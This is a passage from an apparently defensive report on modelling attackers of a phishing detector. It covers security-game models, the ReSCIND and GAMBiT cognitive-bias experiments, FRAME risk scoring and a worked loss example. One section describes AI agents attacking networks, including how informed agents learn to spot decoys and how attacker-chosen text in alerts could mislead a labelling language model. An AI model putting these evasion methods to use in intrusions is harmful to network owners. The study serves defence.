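A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suggested that quantal response had the right form but the wrong measure of value. Their variant, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), keeps the exponential formula and replaces expected value with a weighted sum of what the player sees:

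score = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

This is an odd way to combine a probability with a payoff, since a rational player would multiply them, but Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people rely on simple rules of thumb. They chose the weights that made the recorded choices of 33 players as probable as possible, and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Raising a gate's coverage by ten percentage points therefore lowers its score by 0.985, about as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points. The ratio of its chance of attack to any other gate's falls by about 63%.

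SUQR's predictions were consistent with the players' choices in 51% of 100 sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs to the score lowered SUQR's figure to 44%. Nguyen and colleagues also compared a defence based on SUQR with MATCH, using 22 sets of payoffs per experiment. Across their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games.

| Players and game | SUQR significantly better | No clear difference | MATCH significantly better |
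|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved MATCH, which used SUQR's weighted score and a tuned β, performed almost as well as SUQR, so much of SUQR's advantage probably came from a better account of what players pay attention to. The researchers also chose payoffs for which the algorithms recommended clearly different defences, so the differences would probably be smaller in a typical game.

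The 27 experts were serving in or had left an elite Israeli intelligence unit. When Nguyen and colleagues fitted plain quantal response to each group's choices, λ was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the online workers, so the experts were only somewhat more reliable. A defence designed for perfectly rational attackers did worse than the SUQR defence against the experts in all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly worse in 19. This is fairly direct evidence against assuming that even trained people choose perfectly, although these experts were playing for points, not planning a real attack.

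### Harbours and wildlife parks

The US Coast Guard's PROTECT system used quantal response to schedule patrols. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, it began in Boston in April 2011, reached New York in early 2012 and then spread to Los Angeles and Long Beach. The conference paper *PROTECT* describes this as the first known real-world use of quantal response, and reports that the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success. But terrorist attacks on American harbours are so rare that their absence is very weak evidence that the model described attackers correctly.

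Poaching produces much more evidence about attackers than attacks on harbours do. De Nittis and Trovò point out that parks face many attackers who strike repeatedly and leave records that a model can learn from. Bulk phishing is closer to poaching in these respects.

Repeated games also exposed a problem with SUQR. In some poaching experiments, the fitted weight on patrols was positive, which implied that players were attracted to guarded areas, although they were attacking areas with moderate to very low protection. A later model, SHARP, corrects this by changing how the formula treats probabilities, and also accounts for the results of earlier rounds. Players tended to return to targets similar to those they had attacked successfully and to avoid targets similar to those where they had failed.

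SHARP scores each kind of target by successes minus failures, divided by total attacks, and averages the scores over the rounds. If 30 of 40 attacks on one kind of target succeed in the first round, the score is 0.5. If only 10 of 40 succeed in the next, that round scores −0.5 and the average falls to zero. A phishing operator that learns of most of its successes could calculate the same score for each route past the detector from its own records.

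### Good predictions can still lead to a poor defence

Researchers often chose the model that best predicted attacks and assumed that it would also give the best defence. Ford, Nguyen and colleagues tested this assumption in *Beware the Soothsayer* (2015). In data from the 24-target game, the better predictor also gave the better defence in 91% of comparisons. They then ran a network game in which 394 people chose a path through a graph to a target while the defender guarded some of the links. Prediction error and the defender's results had the expected strong relationship in only 22% to 24% of cases, depending on the error measure.

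The two figures aren't quite comparable. The 24-target data involved only two models, so one always did better and a coin toss would have agreed half the time. The network game compared more models and counted only strong correlations. Even so, a result of about 23% is a poor basis for choosing a defence.

More varied training data roughly doubled the share of strong relationships. Some models learned from games in which the defender's strategy offered players 50 distinct combinations of risk and reward across the 15 graphs. Others learned from about the same number of players, who had faced 86 combinations.

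In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015) argue on theoretical grounds that a model can guarantee a good defence only if the data include attacks on defences similar to the best one and to the one the defender ends up choosing. Suppose the phishing detector's operator has always blocked pages that score above 0.80. Even if a million logged attacks might show exactly how attackers behave at that threshold, the operator could still be badly wrong about what they would do at 0.60. The operator would probably learn more from trying several thresholds for a few weeks each than from another year of records at 0.80. De Nittis and Trovò explain that, in theory, as few as three different defences can be enough to fit a model like SUQR, as long as attackers don't adapt in the meantime.

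The amount of data needed also depends on how much the model assumes. Sinha and colleagues showed that, for a general form of SUQR, the data needed grow only slightly faster than the number of targets. They also developed a method that assumes only that attackers' behaviour changes smoothly as the defence changes. This method predicted poaching in a Ugandan national park better than SUQR, but the data it needs grow faster than exponentially with the number of targets.

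### Why ties matter

In the example with two review queues, the operator spent exactly two thirds of the team's time on appeals and expected a cost of 2. An attacker who follows quantal response is equally likely to choose either of two equally good options, whatever the value of λ, so the expected cost is actually 4, the average of 2 and 6. If the operator plans for an attacker with λ = 1, the best choice is to spend about 52% of the time on appeals, and the expected cost is about 3.3. Against a perfect attacker, the cost of this plan is about 2.9 instead of 2.

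Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, studied the same effect in simulated computer networks. The defender places decoys, fake machines that trap intruders, and the attacker chooses one machine to attack. They built networks of 8 and 16 machines from real software flaws and scored the flaws with two versions of a standard severity scale, which gave four games. In each game they computed one plan for a perfectly rational attacker and six for erratic attackers, with λ from 0.5 to 50, and tested the plans against attackers with each of the six λ values. The plans for erratic attackers did better than the plan for a rational one in all 144 cases, even when the defender had badly misjudged λ.

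They had expected this plan to spread decoys over more machines, but for moderately erratic attackers it usually covered nearly the same machines as the standard plan. The gain came from ties in the standard plan, which left several machines equally attractive to the attacker and relied on the attacker choosing one that suited the defender. In the 16-machine game with the newer severity scale, five machines tied, and the defender's score against erratic attackers was about −77.4 instead of the predicted −76.92. With the older scale, nine machines tied, and the score was about −80 instead of the predicted −63.1.

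In the 16-machine game with the newer scale, planning for mistakes improved the score by only 0.03 to 0.49 points, which is less than 1%. Rahman and colleagues report much larger gains, 46% to 175%, from a separate test of 25 parameter settings, such as different rewards for trapping an intruder. They rescaled the payoffs for each setting but don't explain why the percentages are so much larger. Percentages are unreliable here because adding the same constant to all the defender's payoffs would change the percentages without changing either plan. Rahman and colleagues emphasise the consistency of the gains more than their size.

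They also tested one fixed plan, designed for λ = 2, against 18 kinds of attacker, including some that didn't follow the quantal response formula. It did better than the standard plan against 12, practically tied with it against two, and did slightly worse against the other four, which mostly or always picked a single best target.

In the 8-machine game with the newer scale, the defender did worst against a moderately reliable attacker. The defender's best possible score was −47.3 against a nearly random attacker (λ = 0.1), −51.2 at λ = 0.5 and −48.9 against a perfect attacker. The review-queue example shows why this can happen. The operator can steer a perfect attacker towards appeals, which do less harm, for a loss of just over 2. Against an attacker who chooses at random, the team can always check reports, for a loss of 3. At λ = 0.5 neither approach works well, and the best plan gives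 a loss of about 3.5.

The λ of 0.5 may not describe real people in this game. Rahman and colleagues took their realistic range, 0.5 to 2, from studies of human players whose payoffs ran from −10 to 10, but the simulated attacker's payoffs span well over 100 points. Adjusted for the units, a λ of 0.8 in those studies would be roughly 0.1 in the simulation, and the 144 comparisons didn't include a value that low. At that value, exact ties would still split evenly, but it isn't clear how large the gain would be.

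### From a few gates to a learned detector

These games have a short, fixed list of targets, while an attacker can alter a phishing page in countless ways. A quantal response forecast depends on how the analyst lists the options. If the operator counts the exempt-site route as two variants, each worth 5, the forecast share for that route rises from 72% to 84%, although attackers can do nothing new. The formula also assumes that attackers who leave one route spread over the others in proportion to their existing shares. A real fraudster would more likely move to a route that needs similar skills and tools. Some versions of the formula group similar options, but the analyst still has to choose the groups.

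Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, show how much a researcher may have to simplify evasion to fit it into such a game. They ran nine attacks against 181 image classifiers but gave each side only two choices. The defender chooses an ordinary model or one hardened against attack, and the attacker chooses which type to practise on. Attackers did better on average when they practised on the type the defender used, so the defender could gain by keeping the choice secret. The game models that decision well, but it doesn't predict which altered image an attacker will submit.

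Players in the experiments saw the exact chance of meeting a guard, while an attacker facing a detector has to infer the chance of being caught from its verdicts. Attackers also learn, but most of the models describe a single choice. SHARP tracks successes and failures over several rounds, but it still describes every target by a few features chosen in advance. A fraudster who can test thousands of variants automatically will find a good one much more reliably than a person who gets one attempt, so a λ fitted to people's single choices would overstate how often that fraudster makes mistakes.

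Another approach is to learn to predict the defender's results directly from past data. In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) did this because researchers don't agree on which model of human error fits best. They trained a neural network to estimate how well a defence would do, without giving it any information about how attackers choose. In simulated games about inspecting network traffic, they used 5,000 examples per game, each with a randomly chosen defence. Few operators could try that many defences on real attackers. Even with this much data, when the simulated attackers followed quantal response, the average error was about 25 times as large with 128 targets as with four.

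Quantal response is more useful for forecasting how attackers will divide among a few broad routes, such as exempt sites, false appeals and evasion of the model, than for predicting individual inputs. The operator can fit λ to how attackers switched routes after earlier fixes, then check whether halving or doubling it changes a decision. The operator still needs testers who search for inputs that get through to find out how easily someone could evade the model itself.

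## Whether attackers' cognitive biases can be measured and used

Quantal response treats an attacker's mistakes as random, but a cognitive bias, a systematic tendency to misjudge, leads to mistakes in a predictable direction. A defender who knew an attacker's biases could therefore arrange a network to cause more of those mistakes. In February 2024 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the ReSCIND programme (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses) to find out whether this works.

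ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off Cybersecurity Research Focused on Attackers' Psychology* (2024) describes the ReSCIND programme as the first of its kind. IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* argues that people carry out the most sophisticated and persistent attacks, which already take advantage of human error. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who managed the programme, told CyberScoop that defences don't do the same to attackers.

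### Earlier work on deception

Defenders have long planted decoys on the theory that honest users have no reason to touch them. The Tularosa Study (Ferguson-Walter et al.) tested how decoys affect attackers. It recruited 130 professional red-teamers, who attack organisations' systems with permission to find weaknesses. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that decoys might be present.

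*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) summarises the main result, that participants who had heard deception was possible made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. It also cites a questionnaire study of 47 people in which deception cut the chance of finding a real weakness by about 22%.

Exploratory reanalysis of the Tularosa data also found signs of specific biases, including confirmation bias and the sunk-cost fallacy. A later ReSCIND study gave 111 security experts standard tests of bias rewritten as computer-security problems. According to Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, 81% of the biases known from earlier research also appeared in this study. Security expertise therefore doesn't seem to remove these biases, although a written test is very different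 from an intrusion.

| Bias | Meaning | Example in an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | giving losses more weight than equal gains | avoiding an effective but noisy tool because it might cost the attacker access already won |
| Base-rate neglect | following a striking clue and ignoring how common something is | assuming that an account ending in "-adm" has administrator rights |
| Confirmation bias | favouring evidence for what one already believes | trying a rejected login key again and explaining away each failure |
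| Sunk-cost fallacy | carrying on because of effort already spent | spending hours more on a locked file of little value |
| Availability bias | relying on what comes to mind most easily | opening the file with the most tempting name first |
| Ambiguity aversion | preferring known odds to unknown ones | attacking a standard, well-documented service instead of the company's own software |
| Representativeness bias | judging by resemblance to a familiar pattern | targeting a web page because a short log mentions it often |

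### The GAMBiT experiments

Of the ReSCIND projects, GAMBiT has published the fullest account of an attempt to trigger such biases. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds with 61 participants in total. Volunteers had to pass a screening questionnaire and a test of hacking skill. For the first round, 96 people expressed interest, 27 passed both and 19 finished. The researchers recruited for the other two rounds together, and of 238 people who expressed interest, 73 passed both and 42 finished.

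Participants had two eight-hour days to break into a simulated small business and copy valuable data. Each worked alone in a private copy of the network, starting from a machine with standard hacking tools. The network had 38 virtual machines, including office computers for finance, sales and software development, and its only complete route passed through 13 machines. The researchers recorded keystrokes, commands, network traffic and alerts from Suricata, a program that flags suspicious traffic. Participants filled in personality and decision-making questionnaires beforehand, then kept notes and reported every hour on what they were trying to do.

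The network contained triggers, which are items planted to set off a bias, in the first round (July to September 2024) and the third (February and March 2025). The second round, which began in November 2024, had no triggers and served as the control. The table lists the five triggers that participants met most often. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 19 people.

| Trigger | Intended bias | Met it | Interacted with it |
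|---|---|---|---|
| Password-protected decoy file | sunk cost | 18 (95%) | 10 |
| Note offering a risky shortcut | loss aversion | 17 (89%) | 12 |
| Commands altered to mislead | confirmation, sunk cost | 14 (74%) | 8 |
| Fake administrator accounts | base-rate neglect | 13 (68%) | 9 |
| Files with tempting names | availability | 10 (53%) | 6 |

The fake accounts belonged to a group that normally has administrator rights, but settings elsewhere had removed those rights. An attacker could check this with one command or assume that the accounts were useful. The loss-aversion trigger was a note, supposedly from an earlier intruder. It mentioned login details that were quick but risky to use, and described a slower, more reliable method. The designers reasoned that attackers would see the slower method as a loss of time and take the shortcut.

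### How strong the results are

Beltz and colleagues ranked the machines on the route from 1 (the entrance) to 12 (the deepest targets) and recorded how far each person got. Most never passed rank 2. The control group got further than the two groups that faced triggers, with p = 0.0495 on a Kruskal-Wallis test, which orders all the participants by depth and compares the groups' average positions. If triggers made no difference, a gap this large would still appear in about one experiment in 20. The test also doesn't identify which of the three groups differ.

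| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Depth reached, all three groups | control group furthest | 0.0495 |
| Depth reached, by skill | experts further | 0.0424 |
| Share of commands aimed at the 13 machines on the route | control 67.8%, triggers (third round) 49.5% | 0.003 |
| Whether that gap depended on skill | it did | 0.014 |
| Share of techniques aimed at the machine with the loss-aversion note | higher with triggers | below 0.01 |
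| Number of techniques aimed at that machine, by whether people had met the note | differed | 0.02 |
| Alerts on one machine early in the route | more with triggers | 0.0381 |

Beltz and colleagues also describe four comparisons without a clear effect, bringing the total to 11: use of administrator accounts, the time and the number of commands before a first attempt to gain more rights, and the number of remote logins. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. Correcting for 11 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0045, and the p-value for depth is far above it. The true number of tests is higher, because Beltz and colleagues present only some of their findings.

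Two results would meet the stricter threshold. One is the share of commands aimed at the right machines, which differed by 18 percentage points, nearly one standard deviation. The other is the extra activity on the machine with the loss-aversion note, for which the test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.002. The triggers probably drew people away from the route.

It is much less clear that loss aversion was the reason. The control network had no note, and an attacker without the bias would also investigate a file that mentions login details. To isolate the bias, the researchers would need another group that finds an equally attractive decoy that was not designed to exploit a bias. The rounds also took place months apart, so other changes between them may have contributed.

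### Turning logs into a guess about the attacker

A defence that adapts to an attacker's biases first has to recognise them. GAMBiT's system does this in two steps.

First, a language model reads Suricata's alerts and labels them with techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. To guide the model, the researchers matched the techniques participants reported using with alerts from the same period. Security experts checked these matches before the model received them. Network records add details such as whether an action succeeded.

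The second step uses PsychSim, a program for simulating how people reason about each other. It holds five models of an attacker, each with a different bias, and raises or lowers its belief in each one as actions come in. The sunk-cost model, for instance, assumes that an attacker continues as long as

expected reward ≥ −λ × effort already spent

where λ is the strength of the bias. Suppose an attacker has spent 10 units of effort and expects to lose 2 more by continuing. With λ = 0 the attacker stops. With λ = 0.3 the attacker continues, because −2 is above −3. Each time PsychSim sees someone persist with an unpromising target, it raises the sunk-cost score.

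The language model can invent or miss actions. The researchers checked its output for ten participants and corrected the guide until they found no invented actions in the output for a third of the same ten. Because those participants' data had already shaped the corrections, this test probably overstates the model's accuracy.

The results also depend on what data the model is given. In *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), a language model read participants' notes and found that each person used persistence techniques, which are ways to keep access to a machine, about 14 times on average. A later analysis of network alerts found persistence in only one person out of 33. The rounds may have differed, but more likely network alerts miss much of what an intruder does inside a machine.

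A real attacker could also try to mislead the model, since alerts can contain text that the attacker chose, such as a web address.

More seriously, PsychSim's rules often count sensible behaviour as bias. The score for base-rate neglect rises when an attacker repeats something that worked or drops something that failed. The score for availability bias rises when an attacker targets accounts with names like "admin". Beltz and colleagues concede that this rule overestimates the bias, because such accounts often do have more rights. The five scores also have to add up to 1, so an attacker with five strong biases and an attacker with five faint ones could both score 0.2 on each.

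The definitions of loss aversion also conflict. With the planted note, taking a risky shortcut is a sign of loss aversion, whereas PsychSim defines loss aversion as a preference for actions with a low risk of discovery. Hans and colleagues count efforts to keep access as loss aversion, but PsychSim's designers give the same efforts as an example of a risky action. A defender who combined these measures could conclude from one action that an attacker is both more and less loss-averse.

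### Questionnaire scores and choice of tactics

Two groups of researchers checked whether GAMBiT participants' questionnaire scores matched their behaviour. Hans and colleagues analysed the notes of 17 participants. Those with less appetite for risk used more persistence techniques, but the correlation was not statistically significant (−0.43, confidence interval −0.74 to 0.03, p = 0.065). Appetite for risk was significant in a regression with three other predictors (p = 0.045), but the regression as a whole was not (p = 0.133). The questionnaires closest to loss aversion, which measure how much the wording of gains and losses sways people, had correlations of only −0.09 and −0.20.

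Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, used network alerts from 33 people in the last two rounds to count 1,964 uses of techniques, 71% of them reconnaissance. One of the four questionnaires, the Cognitive Reflection Test, uses puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it moved between machines about 2.3 times as often, relative to reconnaissance, and stole login details 0.42 times as often. Twelve such effects across the questionnaires were significant. Neither skill (p = 0.584) nor the presence of triggers (p = 0.189) predicted the mix of tactics.

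The 12 effects are probably weaker than they look. The counts varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model allows, which makes the standard errors too small by a factor of about √3.64, or 1.9. This makes the tests less cautious, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes them more so. After a rough correction, none of the 12 effects would be significant at the usual level, but two of the questionnaires, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, would still predict the overall mix of tactics. This is reasonable evidence that people's thinking styles affect how they attack, but an operator couldn't use it to forecast what one intruder will do next.

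### Ambiguity and misleading logs

Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic demonstration of ambiguity aversion. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to pick. No belief about the second urn's mix explains this, since someone who expects it to hold fewer than 50 red balls should prefer it when betting on black.

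Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, argue that intruders mostly act under ambiguity because they rarely know the odds of success or discovery. They added a model of ambiguity aversion to PsychSim and applied it to 1,583 observations from 29 GAMBiT participants. The average ambiguity-aversion score was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for loss aversion. The new model gave scores above 0.5 in 15% of cases and the loss-aversion model never did, which Carney and colleagues take as a sign that their model is more decisive. But nobody knows how ambiguity-averse these participants were, so the scores may still be wrong. Carney and colleagues describe the model's settings as largely exploratory.

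Another ReSCIND team tested representativeness bias in hacking contests at conferences in Bangkok and Turin. In *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) gave contestants two websites to break into, each with one vulnerable page and one safe page. In the version with a trigger, the safe page appeared in a log much more often. Contestants saw one site with the trigger and the other without it, so the researchers could compare each person's behaviour under both conditions. Each version had 26 to 30 contestants in Turin and seven to nine in Bangkok.

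The trigger had no significant effect on which page people tried first, on either site or at either event. Hitaj and colleagues then compared how long people spent on pages. On the second site, contestants in Bangkok spent an average of 31 seconds on safe pages with the trigger and 9.5 without it (p = 0.016). Contestants in Turin spent 5.7 seconds on vulnerable pages with the trigger and 17.2 without it (p = 0.008). Neither effect appeared on the first site.

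These two results come from eight comparisons (two events, two sites and two kinds of page). Hitaj and colleagues also recorded each page visit separately, so a few people who kept returning may account for much of the difference. The researchers call their results somewhat contradictory. Even if the effect is real, 20 seconds is a small delay in a two-hour contest.

### Whether the results apply to real intruders

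GAMBiT's participants resembled real attackers in their tools and probably in some of their habits, but Carney and colleagues point out that the exercise had no penalty comparable to getting caught. A criminal who fears arrest might be much more cautious than any participant, and so more loss-averse. But many of the online bank robbers in Moeckel's case files thought the risk was low, so fear of arrest may matter only in countries where the police are likely to act.

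Participants also had only 16 hours. Time pressure encourages people to rely on rules of thumb, and Beltz and colleagues suggest that fatigue and frustration may have made at least one participant more prone to triggers on the second day. A state team can wait for weeks and ask a colleague to check a suspicious find. This should weaken some biases, but the sunk-cost bias may be stronger in a team that has worked on one target for months than in a person who has worked on it for a few hours.

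IARPA justified the programme by pointing to the most sophisticated attacks, but most GAMBiT participants never got beyond the second of 12 ranks, so the results describe moderately able intruders better than elite ones. Skill may also change the effect of the triggers, as the gap in the share of well-aimed commands differed between experts and others.

For the operator of a phishing detector, the attacker most like a GAMBiT participant is one who wants the finance director's password and tests pages by hand. That attacker may well stick with a failing design for too long. A bulk fraudster who tests thousands of pages automatically makes few individual choices that a trigger could influence.

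### AI agents as attackers

ReSCIND assumes a human attacker, but AI agents can now carry out much of an intrusion. Agents built on language models show patterns that resemble human biases. For example, *CogBias* (2026) cites 2024 research which found that the wording of gains and losses affects language models about as much as it affects people.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on a search task, not on hacking. Each agent searched a small set of invented documents, chose which to open and answered a question. The experiments changed one part of the agent's starting point at a time:

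- **Order of evidence:** Putting a document that supports the wrong answer first made agents give that answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models. When agents received all the evidence at once, it was clear in only one.
- **Wasted work:** Some agents began with a record of ten steps down a dead end, and others with an equally long neutral record. One model changed strategy 63.5 points less often after the dead end. Seven models had drops of 4 to 17 points, and one had none.
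- **A wrong suggestion from the user:** Six of nine models lost 15 to 44 points of accuracy, and the other three lost nothing.

The second result looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, but its cause may be different. Human studies link the fallacy to feeling responsible for a bad decision, whereas the agents behaved much the same whether the record described the wasted work as their own or somebody else's. Because models differ, a trigger that stops one may not affect another, so a defender would want to know which model is attacking. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), which is about identifying the attacking model, notes that two recent decoy systems for AI attackers don't try to identify it.

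Actual hacking tasks have provided more evidence about deception than about bias. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 225 pairs of runs by AI agents, with and without alterations to the target's replies before the agents saw them. In one task, where the alterations made successful attacks look like failures, the agents made a median of 14 extra actions and nine extra repetitions, and none of the five models reported the weakness with proper evidence. Wasting an attacker's time this way doesn't depend on any bias, since trying again after an apparent failure is often sensible.

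Decoys may work less well if an agent has an easier way to reach its goal. In exploratory runs in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model ignored every decoy, found a real leaked key and copied the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, which succeeded in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 20 with it closed. Replacing the leak with a fake key also stopped all 20 attempts, and in 19 of them the agent used the fake key and lost its access. The fake key therefore helped to catch the attacker but prevented no more attacks than closing the leak did. In a separate trial, a legitimate AI agent preferred the fake key to the real one it had been given and was locked out, so companies that use fake keys could also lock out their own agents on the same network.

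Cordeiro and colleagues found that AI attackers can easily learn to spot decoys. Across 1,544 attack reports, agents with ordinary instructions identified 19% of the decoys. Agents whose instructions explained the usual signs of a decoy identified 97%, and mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Both groups encountered these signs about equally often. In the Tularosa Study, a warning about deception slowed people down, perhaps because it gave them something to worry about without telling them what to look for. The better-informed agents received specific advice, which an attacker can copy into every agent with almost no effort.

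## Choosing which attackers to defend against, with a worked example

No operator can afford to prepare for every attacker it can describe, so it has to rank them. Expected loss per year gives a common measure:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss from one success

The number of attempts depends mostly on the attacker's motive, money and persistence. The chance of success depends on access, knowledge and the defence, and the loss depends on what the attacker is after. A highly skilled attacker with no interest in the operator therefore ranks near the bottom, as does a determined one who can't get any input to the model. Draft guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, similarly attributes the risk of AI misuse partly to attackers' motivations, resources and constraints.

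### Scoring the attacks on one system

Most published tools rank attacks instead of attackers. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes one meant for people who know their own system well but know little about attacks on machine learning. The system's owner picks one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven are about how much harm a given kind of failure would do, such as wrong answers for inputs the attacker chose, or a stolen copy of the model. Eighteen cover feasibility factors, the conditions that make attacks easier or harder, such as whether the attacker can alter the training data or see the model's scores. The last four cover the type of model, task, data and field.

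ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the system. For a shop that ranks customers' reviews, a general question about manipulating the model's inputs becomes one about how easily the attacker can submit reviews. Software then turns the answers on harm and feasibility into numbers between 0 and 1 and scores each attack in a fixed list.

Suppose an attacker tries out phishing pages to see which ones the detector blocks, and the owner gives these answers (the numbers are invented).

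1. Feasibility is the product of the factors that matter for this attack. The attacker can submit pages freely (1), sees only verdicts (0.5), faces basic checks on inputs (0.5) and has to get past some hand-made features (0.5), which gives 0.125. The software takes logarithms and rescales them so that the hardest attack on the list gets 0 and the easiest gets 1. If those two have products of 0.001 and 0.25, this attack gets 0.87.
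2. The success rate comes from a data set of published attacks. The software averages the results on similar systems and gives closer matches more weight. If the average is 60%, the likelihood is 0.87 × 0.6 = 0.52.
3. Impact combines the harms that the attack can cause. The only one here is a wrong verdict on a chosen page, with a severity of 0.75.
4. The risk score is 10 × 0.52 × 0.75 = 3.9 out of 10.

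The printed formula for impact multiplies together 1 minus each severity, which would give 0.25 here and score worse harms lower. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with severity, so they presumably meant 1 minus that product. The software also sets some scores to zero, for example when an attack needs exact scores but the attacker sees only verdicts.

FRAME was tried on six working systems. One was an email filter that looks for phishing, malware and spam, and the attacker was an outsider who could send emails and see which ones arrived. Evasion by trial and error scored highest, at 7.48. Evasion practised on an imitation model scored 6.867 when that model was trained on similar data and 6.481 when it was trained on the real training data. Two privacy attacks followed: reconstructing emails from the training set (6.222) and membership inference (4.474). The privacy attacks ranked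 unusually high because the filter handles sensitive mail under strict rules.

To check the rankings, Shapira and colleagues showed each list to people who worked on the system, who broadly agreed with it. Three experts on attacks against learned models then discussed each case and rated it together. Their ratings averaged 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. For individual attacks, they averaged 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance.

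These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because everyone saw FRAME's list before judging it, and a plausible list is easy to agree with. Nobody ranked the attacks independently or rated a deliberately wrong list for comparison. The experts did sometimes disagree with an item. For a model that ranks products in search results, they gave the fifth attack an average relevance of 2 out of 10, although FRAME had also scored it only about 1.5.

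FRAME is less useful for choosing between attackers. Its rescaling gives the easiest attack a feasibility of 1 even if that attack is hard, so an employee with wide access and a stranger with almost none could both have a top-rated attack. None of its questions covers the attacker's budget, persistence or expected gain, and the experts asked for a question about the number of queries. The success rates come from research papers, 56% of them on computer vision, so FRAME rates a novice's attacks using results that specialists achieved. ChatGPT extracted the figures from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8.

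Shapira and colleagues' method for re-scoring after a fix probably exaggerates the benefit. In their demonstration on a review-ranking system, they assumed that its owners had retrained it on examples of attacks. They multiplied the top evasion score of 5.984 by 0.3, the attack's success rate after such retraining in published papers, to get 1.795. But the original score already included a success rate. If retraining cut the success rate from 60% to 30%, for example, the score should halve, but this method would reduce it by 70%.

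### A worked example with three attackers

An operator can compare attackers directly by expressing the expected loss from each in dollars. In this example, which uses invented figures, the operator of a phishing detector has identified three attackers.

| | Kit buyers | Fraud group | State team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | quick money | steady income from larger thefts | intelligence from a few chosen people |
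| Access | can publish pages and see whether a browser blocks them | the same, plus many accounts and a bought copy of the logo recogniser | may have a stolen copy of the whole detector |
| Profile | one person with a ready-made kit, a few hundred dollars and a few days; knows nothing about the detector | about eight people with defined roles, tens of thousands of dollars and several months | dozens of specialists, millions of dollars and a year or more |

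An attempt means one campaign, which may use several pages. The loss includes users' losses as well as the operator's own costs. An operator that counted only its own costs would get smaller numbers and perhaps a different ranking.

| Attacker | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kit buyers | 2,000 | 5% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Fraud group | 50 | 20% | $40,000 | $400,000 |
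| State team | 0.5 | 60% | $3 million | $900,000 |

The state team accounts for 60% of the total, but the operator should buy Fix A, which targets the other two attackers, rather than Fix B, which targets the state team. Fix A recognises code that phishing kits share and delays verdicts on new sites. It costs $50,000 a year, cuts losses to kit buyers by 80% and halves losses to the fraud group, saving $160,000 + $200,000 = $360,000. Fix B replaces the model with one hardened against small, calculated changes to a page. It costs $150,000 a year but saves only $90,000, because it cuts losses to the state team by only 10%, since that team can also use exempt sites or deceive a reviewer.

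A saves 7.2 times its cost, so it would still pay for itself if the operator had overestimated both losses sevenfold. Some attackers would switch to other methods, but A would still save $260,000 if switching let the fraud group cause half of its prevented losses anyway.

The case against B depends on a guess that state teams make half an attempt a year. The operator can count kit campaigns in its logs but may never have seen a state team, so that guess could easily be wrong. The table shows how B's saving changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

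| Input | Range | B's yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| State team's attempts a year | 0.05 to 2 | $9,000 to $360,000 |
| Its chance of success | 40% to 80% | $60,000 to $120,000 |
| Loss per success | $1 million to $4 million | $30,000 to $120,000 |
| Share of losses that B prevents | 5% to 15% | $45,000 to $135,000 |

Only the number of attempts can raise the saving above B's cost of $150,000. The break-even point is 0.83 attempts a year, or about one every 14 months. At one attempt every 20 years, the state team would also drop from first place to last, with an expected loss of $90,000.

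These calculations treat a 30% yearly chance of losing $3 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $900,000 a year. An operator that couldn't survive a $3 million loss might reasonably pay more than the expected saving to prevent it.

### Asking experts for numbers that nobody has counted

Operators often have to get such figures from people with relevant experience. Asking them around a table tends to produce the opinion of whoever speaks first or has the most senior job. Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for avoiding this:

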